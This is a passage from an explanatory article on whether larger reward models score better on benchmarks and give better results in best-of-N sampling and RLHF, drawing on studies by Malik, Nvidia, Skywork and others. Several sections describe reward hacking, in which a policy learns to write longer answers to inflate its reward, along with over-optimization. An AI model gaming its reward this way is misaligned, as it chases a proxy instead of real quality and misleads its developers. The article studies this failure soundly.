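| Test | INF-ORM 70B | Best of the four 7B and 8B models |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 88.3 | 92.2 |
| Moral norms | 89.8 | 95.1 |
| Ethical reasoning | 70.3 | 75.1 |

The 70B model, INF-ORM, did not come first on any of these tests. Its result on ethical reasoning is hard to interpret because it depended heavily on the question format. Rewriting the prompt to include an instruction raised its accuracy on one set of everyday moral judgments from 39.4% to 99.6%. The comparison also favors the smaller models because it sets one large model against the best of four smaller ones.

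Ghazaryan and Dönmez say that size and shared training data might explain the correlations they found. When they compared models only within the same base-model family, RewardBench score was no longer linked to avoiding racial or religious stereotypes. Their study therefore gives no evidence that larger reward models are less biased, but it could not have measured the effect of size reliably.

### The case that judging needs less capacity

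The weak size correlation may be accurate, because recognizing a good answer can be much easier than writing one. Checking that a paragraph avoids the letter u is easier than writing a good paragraph without it, and multiplying two numbers to confirm a factorization is easier than finding the factors. If judging needs less capacity than generating, reward models should stop benefiting from extra parameters at a smaller size than chatbots do, and an accurate benchmark would show only a small difference between 8B and 70B models.

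Some results fit this view. Focus scores stopped improving at 4B in Skywork's Qwen3 series, and Safety scores differed by no more than three points between the 8B and 70B models in the pairs that Malik and colleagues trained. On JudgeBench's mathematics questions, Skywork's 3B model scored 87.5, the same as OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest effort setting.

The same 3B model trailed o3-mini by about 24 points on JudgeBench's reasoning questions and 40 on its coding questions, so the argument does not apply equally to every kind of judgment. Factuality is the clearest exception. In Skywork's Qwen3 series, the factuality score rose from 58.2 at 0.6B to 79.8 at 8B, and in all three of Malik and colleagues' pairs, the 70B model scored at least five points higher than its 8B counterpart. One wrong answer in that domain includes an invented scoring rule for cricket. A reward model needs to know the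 real rules to reject it reliably, so checking the answer takes much the same knowledge as writing it.

The opposing view is therefore probably right about tasks such as spotting off-topic answers and wrong about tasks that depend on knowledge. A benchmark of only factual questions would probably have a strong size correlation, one of only Focus and Safety questions would have almost none above 8B parameters, and both benchmarks could be accurate.

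## Whether size matters when a reward model is put to use

Leaderboard scores are fairly good at predicting how well a reward model picks the best of several answers, but much worse at predicting RLHF results. In the most direct test of size, Nvidia ran the same RLHF recipe with reward models of 7B to 72B parameters. The largest produced the best chatbot, although the models' RewardBench scores were only about three points apart.

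### Picking the best of 16 answers

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-N sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, two on mathematics and one each on programming, general reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and open-ended chat. Each reward model then selected the answer it scored highest. The average grades of the selected answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores.

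That correlation is so high partly because some of the reward models are very bad. Individual results are available for 17 of the team's own 8B models, and the correlation across all 17 is 0.92. Without the three trained on reversed labels, it falls to 0.66. So among reasonably good models, a lead of a few points on the leaderboard doesn't guarantee better choices.

Two of the 17 models have the same base model, learning rate and number of passes, and differ only in their preference data. The one trained on Skywork's first collection scored 65.6 on RewardBench 2, and the one trained on the Tulu pairs scored 60.0. In best-of-16 sampling, however, the Skywork model averaged 49.2 and the Tulu model 53.6. Here too, the Skywork pairs raised Focus and lowered Factuality. Of the six RewardBench 2 domains, Factuality correlated most strongly with best-of-N results, while Focus had one of the weaker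 correlations.

A larger base model has roughly the opposite effect on those two domains, so a 70B model may choose answers better than an 8B model with the same overall score. This is a prediction, since the team didn't publish separate best-of-N results for its 70B models.

How much any reward model can add depends on the model that writes the answers. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $N$ is correct is

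$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each answer has probability $p = 0.3$ of being correct, a perfect reward model choosing among 16 answers would find a correct one 99.7% of the time, compared with 30% for a random choice. With $p = 0.95$, it could beat a random choice by only five percentage points. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models to generate the answers, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but so many of the 16 answers were correct that the choice of reward model made less difference.

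### More answers and larger reward models

Drawing more answers raises the chance of getting a correct one, but also of getting a wrong one that the reward model overrates. If the second effect is larger, results get worse as $N$ grows, which researchers call over-optimization. Frick and colleagues found this with many reward models on PPE's programming test.

Liu and colleagues at Skywork found that their second-generation reward models kept choosing better answers on PPE's five correctness tests as $N$ increased, except for the 1.7B model on graduate-level science questions. Its small size doesn't explain this well, because the 0.6B model did improve on those questions.

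The best-of-N portion of RMB shows the same mixture of effects as the leaderboards.

| Reward model | RMB best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 68.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 72.1 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 4B | 74.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 76.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.5 |
| First-generation Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | 61.5 |
| RM-R1, Qwen2.5 Instruct 32B | 65.9 |
| Qwen2 72B Instruct, prompted as a judge | 64.7 |

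The 0.6B model beats a 72B judge, but within the Qwen3 series, accuracy rises by 6.6 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The test's labels come from GPT-4, so it measures agreement with GPT-4's choices, not whether the selected answers are correct.

PPE's correctness tests avoid that problem because a program grades the answers. Frick and colleagues drew pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from the sampled sets and gave them to two reward models from the Athene series. The 70B model picked the correct answer 69% of the time, compared with 62% for the 8B model, and scored higher on all five tests. But Nemotron-340B-Reward scored 61%, the same as Skywork's first 8B model.

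### Why RLHF is a harder test

Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy model unchanged, whereas RLHF updates it over hundreds of steps to raise the reward. If a reward model slightly overrates long answers, the policy can learn to write longer and longer ones. Researchers call this reward hacking. A benchmark with a fixed set of answers can miss the error because the worst examples appear only during training.

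The size of the score differences also matters in training, though most benchmarks ignore it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, samples several answers to one prompt and gives answer $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward model score. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

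The rainbow question from RewardBench 2's Ties domain shows the effect.

| Reward model | Scores for red, green, brown | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 2.8, 1.0 | 0.82, 0.59, −1.41 |
| B | 5.0, 2.0, 1.0 | 1.37, −0.39, −0.98 |

Both reward models have perfect accuracy, but model B's scores would teach the policy to avoid green, even though green is a correct answer. The Ties domain tests for this fault, and it is where 70B base models helped most. Larger reward models might therefore give cleaner training signals than their accuracy suggests, although nobody seems to have tested this directly.

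Doubts that leaderboards predict RLHF results go back to 2024. Frick and colleagues reported that RewardBench scores among the top reward models had come to correlate negatively with RLHF performance. They measured that performance by training one base language model with different reward models and having Chatbot Arena visitors vote on the results. Liu and colleagues at Skywork cite several other studies, including one by Wen and colleagues, as evidence that the correlation is weak or even inverse. A correlation among only the top models is fragile because their scores are close together on a saturated benchmark. The early findings therefore don't show that bad reward models work as well in RLHF as good ones.

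### Seventeen PPO runs at 8B

Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 of their reward models. Each run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and used prompts from the Tulu preference data. Ai2's DPO version of the same model, trained on similar preference data, averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Runs | RewardBench 2 score | Policy average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, normal labels, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
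| Tulu base, reversed labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Tulu base, only Skywork pairs | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

In the first group, reward model scores spanned 19 points, but the resulting policies scored within 1.2 points of one another. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The benchmark could be used to identify reward models bad enough to spoil training, but not to rank the rest.

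The reward model with the highest score, 72.9, raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. It was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same pretraining as Tulu 3 but different post-training. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and policy should come from the same lineage. They saw a smaller drop with a Tulu-based reward model trained only on Skywork pairs, which had different prompts.

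The Llama-based reward model could judge the policy's initial answers well. It had the top best-of-16 result among the 17 models, using answers from the same Tulu model that PPO started from. Its scores probably became misleading only as training changed the answers, though the experiment doesn't show how.

All 17 reward models have 8 billion parameters, so these runs provide no direct evidence about size. They do suggest that the three or four benchmark points a 70B base model usually adds wouldn't matter much by themselves in this setup. The nearly flat results may also depend on the setup. PPO here maximized the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy,

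$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

with $\beta = 0.05$. The penalty limits how far a policy can go in exploiting a reward model's mistakes. The team also reported the best intermediate checkpoint of each run, so any damage later in training would not appear in the results.

### One RLHF recipe, four reward model sizes

For *Nemotron-Cascade*, Nvidia trained Qwen2.5 Instruct models of four sizes on the same 82,000 preference pairs. RewardBench scores rose with size overall and in every section except Chat, where the 32B model's score dipped slightly.

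| Size | RewardBench | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 92.0 | 96.7 | 85.1 | 90.5 | 95.6 |
| 14B | 93.2 | 96.9 | 87.7 | 91.6 | 96.6 |
| 32B | 93.6 | 96.4 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 97.1 |
| 72B | 95.2 | 98.6 | 89.7 | 93.9 | 98.4 |

Scores rise by 3.1 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, and the 72B model makes about 40% fewer errors than the 7B one. As elsewhere, the choice of base model could matter as much as a larger size. A 14B reward model built on Qwen3 scored 91.7 at best, less than the 7B model built on Qwen2.5. A reward model built on WorldPM-72B, which had already had extensive preference training, scored 94.1, about a point less than one built on the ordinary 72B chat model.

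The team then used each of the four reward models to train AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, an earlier Nvidia reasoning model. Training used GRPO with eight answers per prompt and no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The main measure was ArenaHard, a chatbot test in which a language model judges answers to difficult user prompts. Its style-controlled version adjusts the results for length and formatting, so a chatbot can't win just by writing longer answers.

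The 72B reward model produced the highest ArenaHard score under style control. With the 7B reward model, scores with and without style control differed substantially because the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers, as the training curves show. Answer lengths were much more stable with the 72B model. This fits the results on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where style influenced larger Skywork models much less.

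The benefit extended to mathematics, even though the team had kept mathematics problems out of the RLHF prompts. Training with the 72B reward model gave about 3% higher accuracy on AIME25 than training with the 7B one. AIME25 has 30 problems, all from a 2025 American mathematics competition, so the difference is roughly one problem. The text of *Nemotron-Cascade* reports differences within 1% on programming tests, but a figure caption describes noticeable degradation with the smaller reward models.

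The 7B reward model also made training less stable. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to prevent early collapse by changing how they averaged the loss and by squeezing the rewards into the range −1 to 1 (reward shaping). The table gives the best checkpoint before collapse for each method. All three runs included a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

| Method, with the 7B reward model | Training step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style control | AIME25 |
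|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averaged over all tokens | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| Loss averaged within each answer first | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| The same, with reward shaping | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

Averaging within each answer improved all three scores. Reward shaping allowed 400 more training steps, but only the ArenaHard score without style control rose. The other two fell slightly, so the extra training seems to have improved the answers' style more than their substance. With the 72B reward model and a different policy, training was stable without any of these methods, and adding them made little difference.

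This is the best evidence that size matters in use, but the comparison covers only one policy model and one family of reward models, and the researchers acknowledge that RLHF itself adds variance. They also left out the penalty that Malik and colleagues used, which might have restrained the policy trained with the 7B model. The two studies are therefore compatible, since a larger reward model may be most useful when training gives the policy more freedom to exploit the reward model's errors.

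### Newer small models against an older 27B

Liu and colleagues at Skywork ran RLHF on two small policies with four of their own reward models. They scored the trained policies on four chatbot tests, including two versions of ArenaHard.

| Reward model | Seven-benchmark average | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| First generation, Llama 8B | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
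| First generation, Gemma 27B | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

With both policies, the reward models rank in the same order by RLHF results as by benchmark average. The newer 4B model beat the older 27B one by 3.8 points with the Llama policy and 1.2 with the Qwen policy, so better training data can outweigh size in RLHF as well as on a leaderboard. Within each generation, the larger reward model did better, but the two models have different base models, so size may not be the only reason.

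The test probably favored the newer models because the team took its RLHF prompts from the same pool of preference data it had used to build the training set for Skywork-V2. Malik and colleagues had found that unfamiliar prompts lower PPO results.

These results also complicate the advice to match base models, since RLHF evidently can work when the reward model and policy have different ones. The best reward model for the Qwen policy was built on Llama, and training with it produced a policy that outscored Alibaba's chat version of Qwen2.5 7B, 52.3 to 51.2. Nvidia likewise used a reward model built on Qwen2.5 to train policies built on Qwen3, with large gains on ArenaHard. The Ai2 tests mostly covered knowledge, reasoning and programming, while Skywork measured chat quality, which may explain part of the disagreement.

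If a close match turns out to be important, it would limit the use of large reward models, because a 70B reward model can't start from the same weights as an 8B policy. It could start from a larger model with the same post-training, such as Tulu 3 70B SFT for a Tulu 3 8B policy, but Malik and colleagues didn't try this.

### A judge that has the correct answer

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, varied the size of a reward model that had a much simpler job. They trained a 7B vision-language model to decide when to zoom in on part of an image. If its answer did not match the reference answer word for word, a prompted Qwen2.5 Instruct model judged whether the two meant the same thing, as "pink" and "it is pink" do.

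The researchers compared judges with 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B parameters and found that larger judges consistently led to better policies. They attribute this to more accurate feedback on open-ended answers. Any benefit from size is a little surprising, since the judge doesn't need to know the answer or weigh one quality against another.

The result applies only loosely to leaderboard reward models because the judge had no training on preference pairs. Such training might bring a 7B model close to a 72B one on a task this narrow.

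### Accuracy against running cost

An average 8B model takes about 8 minutes to run RewardBench 2 and an average 70B model about 30, which allows a rough estimate of scoring time in RLHF. The benchmark contains at least 7,000 answers, so the 8B model scores about 15 per second and the 70B model about four. Nvidia's RLHF recipe uses 128 prompts per step, eight answers per prompt and about 800 steps, so it requires about 820,000 scores. Scoring would take about 16 hours with the 8B model and 59 with the 70B model, though developers can run several copies at once. The gap in GPU time is probably wider, since the 70B model needs more than one GPU.

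That extra computation can be a modest share of the total, because generating answers and updating the policy also take a lot. Ma and colleagues used eight Nvidia H200 processors to train their 7B policy and two more to run the 72B judge. Training the reward model may take more computation than running it, since a 70B model takes about 1,200 more GPU hours to train than a single-pass 8B one, but a developer can reuse it in many RLHF runs.

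In best-of-N sampling, the reward model has to run again for every question a user asks. Suppose an 8B policy writes 16 answers of 500 tokens each to a 100-token prompt. At two operations per parameter per token, writing them takes about 130 trillion operations. Scoring them takes 154 trillion with an 8B reward model and 1,344 trillion with a 70B one.

With the compute needed to write 16 answers and score them with the 70B model, a developer could write about 84 answers and score them with the 8B model. In practice, the small model's advantage is smaller because writing tokens one at a time is slower than reading them all at once. The additional answers also help only until the small model starts to choose wrong answers that it overrates. Still, a large reward model is easier to justify for training than for choosing among answers, because it runs only during development and users get the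 improved policy without extra compute.
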